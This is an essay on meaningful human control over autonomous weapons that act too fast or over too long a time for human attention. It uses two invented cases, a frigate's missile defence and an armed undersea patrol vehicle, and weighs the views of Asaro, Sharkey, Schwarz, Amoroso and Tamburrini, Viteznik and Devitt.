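# Meaningful Human Control over Weapons That Act Too Fast or Too Long for Human Attention

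## What human control of a weapon means, and how time affects it

Meaningful human control is a requirement that many governments, campaigners and scholars want to place on weapons that can pick out and attack targets by themselves. Roughly, it means that people must understand what such a weapon will do, have real influence over it and answer for the result. People disagree about how much understanding and influence is enough, and the question gets harder when a weapon acts too fast or for too long for people to pay attention. Some weapons choose and attack targets within seconds, while others may wait or patrol for months with almost nothing happening. In both cases, a person can have full authority over the weapon and still have little idea of what it is about to do.

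Two invented cases show how time affects control. In the first, a frigate's radar detects four objects 15 kilometres away, closing at about 300 metres a second, which leaves the ship about 50 seconds. The captain switched the defensive system to automatic an hour earlier. It labels all four objects as missiles, ranks them by danger and launches its first interceptor three seconds after detection. An officer sits at the console with a button that halts firing. Suppose one of the four is actually a friendly jet returning low and fast. She would have to notice the odd track, doubt the label and press the button before the system fires at the jet, even though most of her information is the label itself.

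In the other case, an uncrewed undersea vehicle carrying torpedoes leaves port in March. It is set to attack enemy submarines of one class within a defined area of ocean. Once a week it comes near the surface and sends a short status message, and for five months the messages are all alike. By August, the officer reading them is the fourth to hold the job, and a neutral navy has bought two submarines of the same class. The officer could recall the vehicle at any weekly contact but sees no reason to. The vehicle then detects a submarine between contacts and fires on it.

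Both navies could name the person in charge. The frigate officer had no time, while the officer ashore had months but could not tell when he would need to pay attention.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

A common starting point is Directive 3000.09, the American military's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. The revised directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." (quoted in DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). To engage a target is to attack it. Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the revision changed the 2012 definition only by dropping the word "human" before "operator".

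There is still no internationally agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the research arm of the US Congress. It explains that the American categories depend on the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets and have little to do with technical sophistication. A fairly old weapon can therefore qualify as autonomous, such as the Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters on its own from the early 1990s.

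People outside the Pentagon more often talk about a "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon waits for a person's approval. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a human supervisor stops it. With a human out of the loop, it attacks and nobody can step in. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security article, matches the first two to official categories. "In the loop" is roughly the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapon, which can attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. "On the loop" is closest to its operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

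The definition of autonomous weapons includes those supervised by an operator, so an autonomous weapon with a stop button is still autonomous. The hardware does not always show whether the operator is in the loop or on the loop, because that depends as much on how a military uses the weapon as on how engineers built it. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target, which would put that person in the loop.

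A larger weakness of the loop vocabulary here is that it describes what a person can do to the weapon, but not whether that person knows enough to do it well. The frigate officer is on the loop. The officer ashore is on it for a few minutes a week and out of it the rest of the time, but these descriptions don't explain what was wrong in either case.

American policy treats the two weapons differently, though. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), an autonomous weapon normally needs approval from senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. Operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships or bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt from that review if their targets are objects and not people. The frigate's system would qualify for the exemption, but the undersea vehicle, which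 hunts crewed submarines, would not. The wording may change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for a review every year after that.

### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies whatever the weapon. Three of its principles matter most here.

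- Distinction obliges attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or civilian property.
- Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
- Precautions oblige those who plan and order attacks to do what they feasibly can to verify targets and spare civilians, and to call an attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

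All of these require judgments about facts that go out of date. On the frigate, they change within the 50 seconds. The undersea vehicle's March orders rested on the assumption that any submarine of that class belonged to the enemy, which was false by August.

### How "meaningful" got into the phrase

Article 36, a London organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013, calling for such control "over individual attacks". Diplomats then began discussing autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional weapons. Many of them could agree on the phrase, partly because nobody had settled its meaning.

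In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the April 2016 talks, Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 traced the demand for meaningful human control to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them to, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

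The ban on having no control at all excludes little in practice, because somebody set the limits of almost any real weapon and switched it on. Nearly all the difficulty comes from the point that pressing a button to approve an attack without understanding it is not control. If so, failing to veto an attack without understanding it can hardly be control either, and the frigate officer is in that position.

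On the word itself Roff and Moyes were relaxed. They used "human control" and "meaningful human control" interchangeably, and took the adjective mainly as a sign that states still had to define the concept together. They did list what strengthens control over any technology:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the aim, the technology and the setting.
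- People act in good time, and timely intervention remains possible.
- Identifiable people are accountable.

The item about timing is flexible, since they allowed "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days. No person can intervene within a picosecond, which is a trillionth of a second, and they accepted that for systems faster than people, the intervention could come from another system or process. They also left open how far from an attack, in distance or time, a person may be and still control it. They were stricter about the start, requiring a person to activate the weapon while the information behind that decision is still relevant, as it was for the undersea vehicle in March.

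They also tied control to the "attack" in the legal sense, which is a smaller unit than a whole operation or strategy. The choice of unit matters a lot for slow weapons. If the five-month patrol counts as one attack, a decision in March might cover all of it. But if each torpedo launch is a separate attack, someone has to explain how that decision gives control over a launch in August.

Ten years later there was still no treaty. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, an opinion piece for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Holland Michel (2026) put much of the blame on the word "meaningful". States had spent over a dozen years on the talks, and he saw little or no chance that they would agree on common measures soon. He argued that people who want a total ban take "meaningful" to imply a hand on the trigger, while others can stretch it to include an engineer who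 coded part of the targeting software years before the battle. He also found the word too passive, because a military could set up a chain of command and a kill switch and call that meaningful control without ever requiring anyone to use either.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) mentions the question of whether to drop the adjective "meaningful" but doesn't settle it. The obvious reason to keep it is that, as the point about the button shows, "control" alone would include nominal approval. An operator who clicks "yes" at every prompt without looking controls the weapon in the plain sense that it would not have fired otherwise. Holland Michel also wants more than bare control, and proposes "mindful" control, in which the user is present, conscious and undistracted, and decides by deliberate judgment.

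The word "meaningful" is vague, but the claim that it has held up agreement is harder to accept. Holland Michel himself counts the general dysfunction of multilateral diplomacy among the causes. The American directive avoids the phrase "meaningful human control" and asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is no more precise. Just Security recounts that American diplomats described that standard in 2016 as deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment varies with the setting. States that disagree about whether writing software can amount to control over an attack would presumably still disagree if the adjective were changed.

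Time also makes the term "mindful" hard to apply. "It is impossible to rush a mindful act," Holland Michel writes. On the frigate, this either rules out the defensive system or means that the mindful act took place an hour earlier, when the captain switched the system to automatic. Holland Michel doesn't say which. With the undersea vehicle, an operator would have to stay undistracted for five months, which nobody can do.

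### Three ways to lose track of a weapon

Devitt analyzes human control in terms of moral responsibility. On the account she adopts, a person who is morally responsible for a decision must be free to make it, know enough and be capable of making it, and be able to reasonably foresee its consequences. She also cites Peter Asaro's 2012 requirement that whoever verifies a target and starts a lethal attack have enough time to deliberate, as well as training, information and accountability. If the person lacks the time or the knowledge, they may no longer meet these conditions. If the weapon then causes harm and nobody else meets them either, the result is what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

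She distinguishes three problems for people who use autonomous systems. The most familiar is using many systems at once. An operator with a single drone might have a minute to think. If sixty drones all need a decision in that minute, the operator has one second for each and can no longer follow what is going on, even though no individual drone has changed.

The frigate faces the problem of fast tempo. Devitt's examples are automatic countermeasures against incoming missiles and cyber defences that strike back once a threat passes some threshold. These systems respond before a person could understand what is happening, so having a person present adds little control.

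The slow-tempo problem gets much less discussion. The system hibernates, acts rarely or does very low-risk things for long stretches, such as crossing deep ocean at a few knots. A person could follow every step and learn almost nothing. Devitt's main illustration is long-range undersea surveillance, which need not involve weapons, though she points out that an unarmed vehicle may still damage a protected reef or stray into another state's waters. She suggests that a system's log could skip the empty stretches and alert a person when something changes. The Bluebottle, an ocean surveillance vessel, already works a little like this. It switches from autonomous to remote operation when it needs human oversight, for instance to avoid a collision. This requires a working communications link, which a submerged vehicle doesn't have between weekly contacts.

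Devitt's remedy for both fast and slow systems starts with rehearsal at a human pace. Before a mission, people would watch a simulation of the system. A fast system would be slowed down so that they could work through each decision, and a slow one would be sped up so that months of behaviour fit into one session.

When Devitt writes of operations in "faster than real time", she means that the weapon acts faster than a person can understand and respond. Engineers who build simulations use the same phrase for a model that runs faster than the clock, which can simulate a five-month patrol in an afternoon. In the engineering sense, rehearsals run faster than real time for slow weapons and slower than real time for fast ones. From here on, the phrase has Devitt's meaning unless the subject is simulation.

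### Four views of what control requires

Some hold that a person must judge each attack as it happens, and that a weapon too fast or too slow for this should not make the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross leans toward this view, asking for effective supervision and timely intervention. Devitt thinks that commanders can make the judgments beforehand and record them in a written directive, much as patients leave instructions for when they can no longer decide. A third group holds that control lies in the chain of command and the weapon's design, and that no one has to be paying attention at the moment of attack. A fourth group thinks human supervision matters less than whether the weapon behaves as it should, and would therefore focus on testing and certifying it.

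These views differ partly on moral questions, but also to a large extent on factual ones. If people can make sound decisions in a few seconds, the frigate officer's button gives her some control. If they can't, it may serve mainly to make her take the blame. If people can stay alert through months of uneventful monitoring, the officer ashore is a real safeguard. The case for deciding in advance depends on how long an earlier decision can properly govern a later attack, and how much the world can change in the meantime.

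## The view that a person must judge each attack as it happens

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro proposed a treaty built on the single principle that no use of force in war may take a human life without an informed and considered human decision about that life. In 2009 he helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which called for international talks on limiting such weapons.

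Asaro requires more than a person somewhere in the process. Under the conditions that Devitt cites, that person must also have time to deliberate, training and information, and must be accountable. Asaro describes someone with little training who watches a list of targets stream down a screen and presses a button for each one. Without time or information, this person may be "no better than an automaton". Most of us would blame such a person less for a wrongful death, and Asaro argues that anyone who designs a system so that its operators will probably have to decide like this is acting irresponsibly. He would presumably blame the frigate officer much less than whoever gave her that console.

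*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a statement in which American diplomats accept the point about the button but draw nearly the opposite lesson, that automation can be a way of implementing judgment. But the judgment a commander or programmer can build into a weapon is about kinds of situation, while Asaro wants a judgment about the particular people being targeted.

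### Why a correct result is not enough

One objection is that civilians care much more about whether the missile hits them than about how carefully somebody thought beforehand. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had suggested that engineers could program the laws of war into a weapon, which might then break them less often than soldiers do. Asaro answers that this confuses the empirical question of whether a machine could perform well enough with the moral question of whether it should make the decision at all. He thinks it should not, however well it performs.

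Part of Asaro's case is about what the law requires. Under Red Cross guidance, a civilian who may have joined the fighting loses his protection from attack only if his act is likely to do enough harm, causes that harm directly and aims to help one side at the other's expense. A man firing a rifle might meet all of these conditions, or he might be defending his family. Somebody has to interpret what he is doing and why. Proportionality is harder still, because there is no fixed way to weigh lives against military advantage. Asaro thinks people partly decide how much each is worth as they make the judgment. If he is right, there is often no independent standard for testing the machine's judgments.

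He also compares killing in war with a trial. He argues that we should refuse an automated judge, however accurate, because due process includes the right to question a rule and its application before someone who can understand the challenge. The comparison is imperfect because a defendant can argue back and appeal, while a soldier under attack gets no hearing even from a human enemy.

The argument from command seems stronger. An officer may delegate the authority to use force because the subordinate is also a responsible person, but the officer must still oversee what the subordinate does. A machine cannot take on responsibility, so Asaro concludes that nobody can delegate this authority to one. The argument then depends largely on whether switching on an autonomous weapon counts as delegating a decision or as using a tool. The philosopher Robert Sparrow faces the same difficulty in *Robots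 and respect*, where he defends the intuition that these weapons fail to respect the humanity of the enemy. He concedes that his strongest argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is just the means by which a commander kills, what respect requires becomes largely a matter of convention.

Asaro's principle could lead to more deaths. Suppose a machine working alone wrongly attacked one target in a hundred, and a person reviewing its recommendations wrongly attacked two. Asaro would still require a person to review each attack. He adds that a machine this accurate could advise the person, who would then make better decisions too. But that requires time to take advice, and there is hardly any on the frigate.

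He does allow that negotiators could debate exemptions for borderline systems such as anti-ballistic missile defences. His principle protects human lives, and an incoming missile has no one aboard. On the frigate, however, a system meant to shoot down missiles is about to kill a pilot.

### Which kinds of supervision Sharkey rejects

Asaro's conditions do not tell a military which arrangements would pass. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, tried to do that for diplomats at the UN talks. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and another founder of Asaro's committee, adapted five levels of control from research on how people supervise machines:

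1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. Sharkey calls this the ideal.
2. A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack. He could accept this if the person really deliberates.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack. He rejects this.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack. He rejects this too.
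5. A program selects a target and attacks with no human involvement. He rejects this as well.

His reasons come from psychology. People reason quickly and automatically when they ride a bicycle, but slowly and deliberately when they make a diplomatic decision. Deliberation takes attention and memory, so stress or hurry easily disrupts it and automatic reasoning takes over. People then settle ambiguous cases without feeling any doubt, favour whatever someone has just suggested, and build a story from the evidence at hand without considering what is missing. They may think people loading muckrakes onto a truck are loading rifles, or that a man firing a gun is hostile because they haven't looked around and seen the wolf that is after his goats.

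A short veto period makes all of this worse, because the attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it. Sharkey objects that this arrangement undermines legal presumptions that protect civilians. An officer who is still unsure when the time runs out has in effect allowed the attack. The frigate's system is at level 4, and Sharkey's guidelines make no exception for missile defence.

Sharkey's case against level 3 is less convincing. He argues that operators come to trust the machine's choice and stop looking for evidence against it, and he cites an experiment on a missile-control interface. But he gives a similar warning about level 2, where a ranked list tempts people to take the target at the top, and he thinks enough time and attention can solve that problem. It isn't obvious why they could never do the same when the machine proposes only one target. Choosing between targets may force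 a comparison that approving one does not, but he doesn't argue this.

He also requires the person in charge to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" when starting a specific attack. The undersea vehicle's operators lack this awareness, as do many artillery officers firing at something over the horizon. Taken literally, the condition would rule out much ordinary warfare that doesn't involve autonomous weapons. A weaker version, requiring the person to know enough to judge the specific attack lawful, would still exclude the undersea vehicle.

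### Schwarz's doubt that anyone can have control

Sharkey assumes that a person with enough time and a decent interface can control a weapon. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, is less hopeful. Elke Schwarz, of Queen Mary University of London, is concerned with weapons in which artificial intelligence helps to find and select targets while a person remains part of the process. Her argument runs roughly like this:

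1. Control over killing is morally meaningful only if the person can act as a moral agent. The conditions resemble Devitt's: knowledge, foresight and a decision that is the person's own.
2. Machine interfaces shape how people think, which weakens their ownership of the decision.
3. Operators cannot adequately examine outputs that a system derives from patterns in data, so they do not know enough.
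4. Machines act too fast for people to reflect or step in.
5. These weapons therefore cannot guarantee the conditions for moral agency, and meaningful control over them may be out of reach.

She takes the opening premise from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. She bases the claim about interfaces on Sharkey's points about psychology, and adds that people tend to treat an opaque machine as an expert and themselves as novices. Once someone is shown on a screen as a target, operators may read ambiguous details as further confirmation.

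Schwarz's example of a hidden flaw is a neural network, a program that learns from examples, which researchers trained to tell wolves from dogs. It learned to look at the background of the pictures, because the wolves tended to stand on snow and the dogs on grass. An operator who saw only the label "wolf" would not know this. By contrast, she writes, a subordinate may know a human commander's background and prejudices well enough to challenge a bad order. People did discover the network's flaw, but they had time and a set of pictures, and an operator in the middle of an attack has neither.

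Schwarz cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people may learn too late when to turn off a machine that handles data faster than they can follow. She points to Phalanx, an automatic ship-defence system that finishes its work within seconds. She also thinks machine predictions themselves create urgency, by pushing operators towards an action before they have decided whether any action is right.

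Schwarz is therefore "doubtful" that people can keep the control that a morally meaningful decision needs.

The limits she describes are real, but they vary with the weapon. She concedes that training and long experience with one system might overcome the cognitive problems, but argues that engineers keep updating AI software, so the operator's understanding keeps going out of date. A navy could freeze the software for the length of a deployment, though the system would lose some performance. Some systems are also less opaque than others. A defensive system that ranks radar tracks by speed and heading under fixed rules will make mistakes, but officers can learn what kinds to expect. And in many attacks, the weapon can wait until a person has had time to judge.

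A defender of Schwarz could reply that solving one problem is no use if another remains, since a moral agent needs all of the conditions at once. Even if the frigate's software were perfectly transparent, the officer would still have only three seconds. This is a good reply for the frigate, but it doesn't show that every AI-assisted attack must fail at least one condition, as Schwarz would need to show to doubt that control is achievable at all.

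Her doubt is more persuasive as a prediction about what militaries will do. They want these systems largely for their speed, and most of the remedies would reduce it. According to a post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre, operators could be insubordinate if they take too long and break the laws of war if they don't consider enough. Under that pressure, many would presumably approve attacks quickly. But even if militaries refused conditions they could meet, meaningful control would still be possible.

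Schwarz wants to keep the legal concept of meaningful human control, which she thinks can secure some minimum of human involvement. But in an earlier ICRC blog post, *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, she warned against confusing that concept with a real ability to make moral decisions about life and death. She also fears that people who leave such decisions to machines will lose the skill of making them. In a later article, *Crimes of dispassion*, she and Neil Renic extend this worry and argue that autonomous killing dehumanises the people who inflict it as well as its victims.

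If she is right, Asaro's remedy may not work either. He wants a properly prepared person to judge each attack, but she doubts that any amount of preparation would be enough once AI has framed the choice. That would be a reason to keep AI out of targeting, even in the advisory role that Asaro welcomes.

### A strict default with exceptions

Sharkey applies the same scale to every weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, borrow his five levels, with slight changes, and let the required level depend on the weapon and its use. Daniele Amoroso is an international lawyer and Guglielmo Tamburrini a philosopher of science. They start from what the human is there to do, and give the person three roles:

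- As a "fail-safe actor", the person prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm.
- As an "accountability attractor", the person can bear criminal responsibility if the weapon's conduct breaks international law.
- As a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

The fail-safe role would make sense even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers, because machines make different kinds of mistakes. Researchers looking for weaknesses in image-recognition systems have caused them to misclassify school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. Most people would spot such an error immediately, so a person and a machine together may do better than a machine alone, even one that is very accurate on average. The accountability role comes from criminal law, which requires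 intent or knowledge for a war crime. If a weapon does something bizarre, its commander and engineers can say that they could not have foreseen it, and a court may find nobody to convict.

By default, Amoroso and Tamburrini require level 1 or level 2, so a person either selects the target or chooses among a program's suggestions. Anything lower needs an exception that states have agreed on internationally. They would write each exception as an if-then rule covering what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works, and they suggest where such rules might be acceptable:

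- A human veto (level 4) might be enough for purely defensive systems that attack only objects. Israel's Iron Dome is an example when it is shooting at incoming rockets and shells.
- Human approval (level 3) might be enough when planners have already chosen the target and the operator only has to confirm that nothing important has changed.
- Approval might also be enough for attacks on people or crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as a desert or the high seas.

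They reject level 5 unless the limits on time and area are so tight that a human clearly still makes the targeting decision. States would have to negotiate every exception, so the strict rule would automatically cover an unforeseen weapon. The Red Cross's treaty proposals do not include this default.

The frigate's system could qualify for the exception at level 4. This is a little odd, because Amoroso and Tamburrini insist that the human must fill all three roles in every case. They also warn that faster weapons may leave operators with "only the illusion of meaningful human control". When the target is a missile, there is no life-or-death decision to make about it, and the captain who switched the system on can answer for what it does. But an officer with three seconds to act is a weak fail-safe. The main justification for the exception is that shooting at missiles kills no one, which holds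 only as long as the system can tell a missile from a jet.

The undersea vehicle fails their test because it attacks at level 5. Its five-month patrol also counts against it. They worry about the Harpy NG, a newer version of the Israeli anti-radar drone, because it can circle for up to nine hours, during which the enemy may move a radar transmitter next to a school. Five months leaves far more time for such changes. The vehicle also casts doubt on their example of the high seas, which they treat as a simple environment because no civilians are present. Even there, it mistakes a neutral navy's submarine for an enemy's.

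### The five-second floor

Asaro and Sharkey both demand enough time to deliberate, but neither says how much. Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack. In ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, she argues that Congress should write this minimum into law. The rule would cover non-time-critical attacks on people or "platforms", such as ships and vehicles. Military services could set longer delays, and commanders could waive the minimum when operations required it. Systems that shoot down projectiles already in flight would be exempt, because physics determines how quickly they must act.

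She bases the figure partly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers could not build even minimal awareness of their surroundings, and they kept improving with more time, up to about seven seconds. For an upper bound, she cites combat research in which position updates delayed by about ten seconds made identification worse.

This evidence better supports the claim that a second or two is far too short than the claim that five seconds is enough. A driver has to work out what is happening on the road, which is easier than deciding whether the people on a boat are lawful targets. The ten-second figure measures how old the information was, so it is little evidence of how long a person with fresh information should think. Viteznik also discusses a Patriot missile operator who had less than ten seconds and did not prevent an attack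 on an allied jet. She accepts that a five-second minimum would not have solved that problem and says only that it could make a solution possible. By Asaro's standard, five seconds might be enough to notice that something is wrong but would rarely be enough to deliberate.

The proposal also doesn't specify what happens if the operator does nothing. The weapon could fire when the five seconds run out, which is Sharkey's level 4, or wait for approval, which is his level 3. He rejects both. The operator with sixty drones would need five minutes to spend five seconds on each, so a single five-second pause for all of them would give her less than a tenth of a second per drone. The minimum would have to apply to each decision separately, which would limit how many weapons one person could supervise.

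### If the other side does not wait

The usual objection to requiring a delay is that an opponent may not do the same. Viteznik concedes that her five-second minimum will be a disadvantage if China or Russia fields weapons that attack at machine speed. She replies that American forces already cope with delays in their data links, and that the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems leave supervisors a few seconds to step in. But she puts those windows in the low single digits of seconds, so some may be shorter than the one she proposes. She would also let commanders waive the rule for operational need, which answers the objection more directly but may weaken the rule too much. Facing a fast opponent is a need that would lead a commander to waive it, so the delay would disappear in the fights where people were under most pressure.

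Someone who accepts Asaro's principle can instead answer that the military should not automate a mission that leaves no time for human judgment. The consequences depend on the mission. Without an automated defence, a tank crew would be hit by an incoming anti-tank rocket, which is why Viteznik would exempt defences against projectiles and Amoroso and Tamburrini would let states exempt them. A planned strike on a building can usually wait five seconds, or five minutes, however fast the other side reacts.

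Crewed attackers are a harder case for the rule. Viteznik imagines an officer on a destroyer whose targeting system recommends firing on a fast attack boat closing on an aircraft carrier. At 50 knots, the boat would cover about 130 metres in five seconds. If it launched missiles in that time, the exempt defences could shoot at them. Waiting would still put the carrier in more danger than firing at once, so the objection has some force. But talk of a race between machines overstates it, because much of that race would be between projectiles and defences that the rule exempts.

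Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that weapons that react to one another faster than people can follow might start a conflict nobody intended. Tying every side's attacks to human reaction times reduces that risk. An American law could not achieve this alone, since it would bind only one side.

A minimum decision time would not help with the undersea vehicle, because no one is in contact to receive its recommendation. The vehicle would have to come near the surface, request approval and wait, by which time the submarine might have left or heard it. Under Asaro's principle, the navy could still send the vehicle to find submarines and report them at its weekly contact, but could not let it fire on its own. A navy that wanted to keep the torpedoes would have to argue that a decision made in March can substitute for a judgment made in August.

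## The view that commanders can decide in advance: advance control directives

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, thinks a commander's decision can govern a launch months later if the commander makes it carefully enough and writes it down. This document, which she calls an advance control directive, authorises and limits what an autonomous system may do when people cannot usefully intervene. Advance control planning is the simulation, expert advice and deliberation that come before the directive.

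Devitt starts from a position close to Sharkey's. She argues that practice can speed up quick, automatic judgments, even ethical ones, but not slow, reflective reasoning. For example, soldiers can rehearse stopping to give first aid although it delays the mission, and pilots can drill their responses to more finely drawn targeting rules. She accepts that psychologists dispute whether the mind divides this neatly, but her argument only needs some moral decisions to take time. Sharkey concludes that the weapon must wait while a person reasons, whereas Devitt concludes that the person should do this reasoning before the weapon is deployed.

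Her model is the advance care directive, a document in which patients leave instructions for their doctors. It interests her because it lets a person's decision validly direct what others do later, even when the result may be suffering or death, while that person stays responsible for the decision.

Her main claim is that if people consider an autonomous weapon justified in a particular case, it ought to have a directive that sets out the justification and lets others scrutinise it. She does not argue that such weapons are generally justified or promote any particular use of them. She writes "iff" ("if and only if"), which read strictly also means that an unjustified weapon should get no directive. On either reading, having a directive doesn't make the use of a weapon justified, since a commander could write a meticulous directive for an unlawful attack.

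Devitt lists some less controversial uses of autonomy, including robots that search tunnels for trapped miners, smart torpedoes that disable a ship and automatic cyber defences. She infers from uncontroversial cases that autonomy itself is not the problem and that people should object to particular objectives or actions. The mine rescue example supports only part of this inference. It shows that a machine may properly act alone, which Asaro never denied, but it has no bearing on his objection to machines deciding to kill.

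### Changing the speed of events

On the frigate, the engagement lasts 50 seconds. In a simulation, the captain and a group of advisers could spread it over two hours and stop at every step to ask what the radar has detected, how likely each track is to be a missile and how bad a mistake would be. They might discover that the system can't tell a missile from a friendly jet returning low and fast. Without the time pressure of a real engagement, the captain could then order aircraft to come back along a fixed corridor and bar the system from firing into it, although this would leave a gap that an enemy might use.

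A useful rehearsal of the undersea patrol has to skip the empty weeks, as the log that Devitt proposes would, and slow down for the encounters. If a simulation compressed five months evenly into three hours, it would run about 1,200 times faster than real time, and a 20-minute encounter with a submarine would last one second.

She also hopes that rehearsal will preserve people's sense of agency, the feeling that an outcome is their own doing. A gardener can feel responsible for a harvest six months after planting. But people watching a machine that does almost nothing, or acts too fast, tend to stop feeling that they have any part in what it does, and may avoid intervening for fear of blame. Feeling responsible is also different from having been in control, since a gardener can take credit for a harvest that was good because of the weather.

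Commanders should practise with bad information too. Devitt describes an add-on for a war-gaming program that delays messages, corrupts data and adds errors to sensor readings, so that subordinates in the game carry out orders the commander never intended. The add-on needs more development before anyone can validate it, but it shows that militaries already have some of the tools for this kind of practice.

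Little evidence yet shows that rehearsal at an altered speed works. Devitt reports no experiment in which commanders who rehearsed this way wrote better directives, and she notes that most simulator research on attention has run at normal speed. She cites a finding that training people to handle uncertain information, away from time pressure, can help them decide faster in real time. But those people still made the final decision themselves, so the finding may not carry over to writing rules for a machine.

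### What makes the commander responsible

Devitt applies her conditions for moral responsibility, which she calls autonomy, knowledge and capability, to the commander who signs the directive.

Autonomy here means that the decision is the commander's own. Kant's version demands freedom from fear and desire, which Devitt acknowledges some people find too demanding. John Stuart Mill's version lets people take advice and be persuaded, provided that their own reasoning settles the matter. On either account, commanders have not made the decision themselves if they sign a directive because software recommended it, or if their staff passed on only the facts that suited the staff's agenda. The law also requires commanders to judge proportionality for themselves, although courts compare their judgment with that of a "reasonable military commander".

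Deciding in advance still leaves a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Devitt expects AI to model the outcomes of many options during planning, so Schwarz's worry that interfaces shape people's judgment applies to planning too, though planners have time to check the output.

Knowledge is harder to secure. Military writers usually speak of situation awareness, which means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Devitt wants commanders to develop this awareness in advance by mapping out future scenarios in enough detail to be responsible for them when they occur, even while out of contact. She draws on informed consent in medicine, where a patient's directive carries more legal weight after good, sustained conversations with a medical team than after a single chat. She thinks an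 attack is likewise more responsible if commanders prepared it with care and expert advice. But a commander writing a directive in March cannot perceive anything about August and has to rely entirely on anticipation.

By capability, she means mental fitness for an unusual kind of command. The commander must be able to:

- reason through complicated hypothetical cases and the probabilities in them
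- follow chains of cause and effect between people and machines
- know how the system reasons and what makes it stop
- convey intent to the system and interpret its reports, including its measures of confidence.

Commanders need more patience for long hours in simulation and less of the courage under fire that Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century theorist of war, emphasized. States could test officers for these qualities. The officer who signs the directive would need to know the system intimately. Devitt suggests that, as a general rule, more senior commanders should understand the directives signed by officers below them and accept ultimate responsibility.

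Devitt calls people in something like the frigate officer's position "cooked apples". They are sane and well-meaning, but a complex system has left them without the awareness or influence that responsibility requires. With a directive, the captain who planned the defence would answer for it instead, and she hopes this would avoid a responsibility gap.

Devitt considers whether the planning team should share the responsibility. She compares this with Australian proposals to make the company behind a self-driving car's software liable for crashes while the software is driving. She rejects that model for war because acts of war express political intent, and she thinks outsiders must be able to trace them to specific people.

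### Dividing command between people and the machine

The military historian Martin van Creveld listed eight functions of command in his 1985 book *Command in War*. Devitt divides each function between the people who plan and the system that acts under their directive.

| Function of command | What people do in planning | What the system does on the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Collect information | Compile past data on both sides and the likely weather and terrain | Gathers current data and flags departures from the directive's baseline |
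| Store, filter and display it | Build a digital replica of the battlespace and vary the displays | Processes data on board as the directive requires |
| Assess the situation | Examine scenarios at normal, fast and slow tempo, with lawyers and technical experts | Compares sensor data with the directive's scenarios |
| Analyse objectives and find alternative means | Try out different means and set limits on action | Uses the approved means, given current data and the chance of success |
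| Decide | Set the options and the conditions that trigger them | Selects within those options, for instance if a fuel leak cuts its range |
| Plan from the decision | Set the sequence of actions | Carries out the sequence |
| Send orders and check that recipients understand them | Send orders in simulation and check how the system handles them | Carries out the orders within the limits |
| Monitor and start again | Use feedback from simulated missions to adjust the limits | Records its actions and reports when contact resumes |

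Monitoring changes the most. In van Creveld's scheme, commanders watch what happens and begin the cycle again with new information. In Devitt's, they do this during rehearsal and between missions, when they apply the lessons of one directive to the next. The commander's part of the cycle stops during the patrol. Giving orders changes too. A human subordinate can ask what an order means or point out that it is out of date, but with a machine, planners can only run it through scenarios and see whether it behaves as they intended.

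Devitt acknowledges that plans fail, quoting the Prussian general Moltke's remark that no plan of operations reaches with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. At Goose Green, in the Falklands War, a detailed phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. Mission orders, which set an aim and leave the method to subordinates, might have served them better. She concludes that both commanders and autonomous systems need to be agile. But she also expects directives to be more detailed than orders to people, with approved decision paths for a wide range of scenarios. These two demands are hard to satisfy together, because a rigid directive repeats the mistake at Goose Green, while a loose one leaves the machine to make judgments that the commander should have made beforehand.

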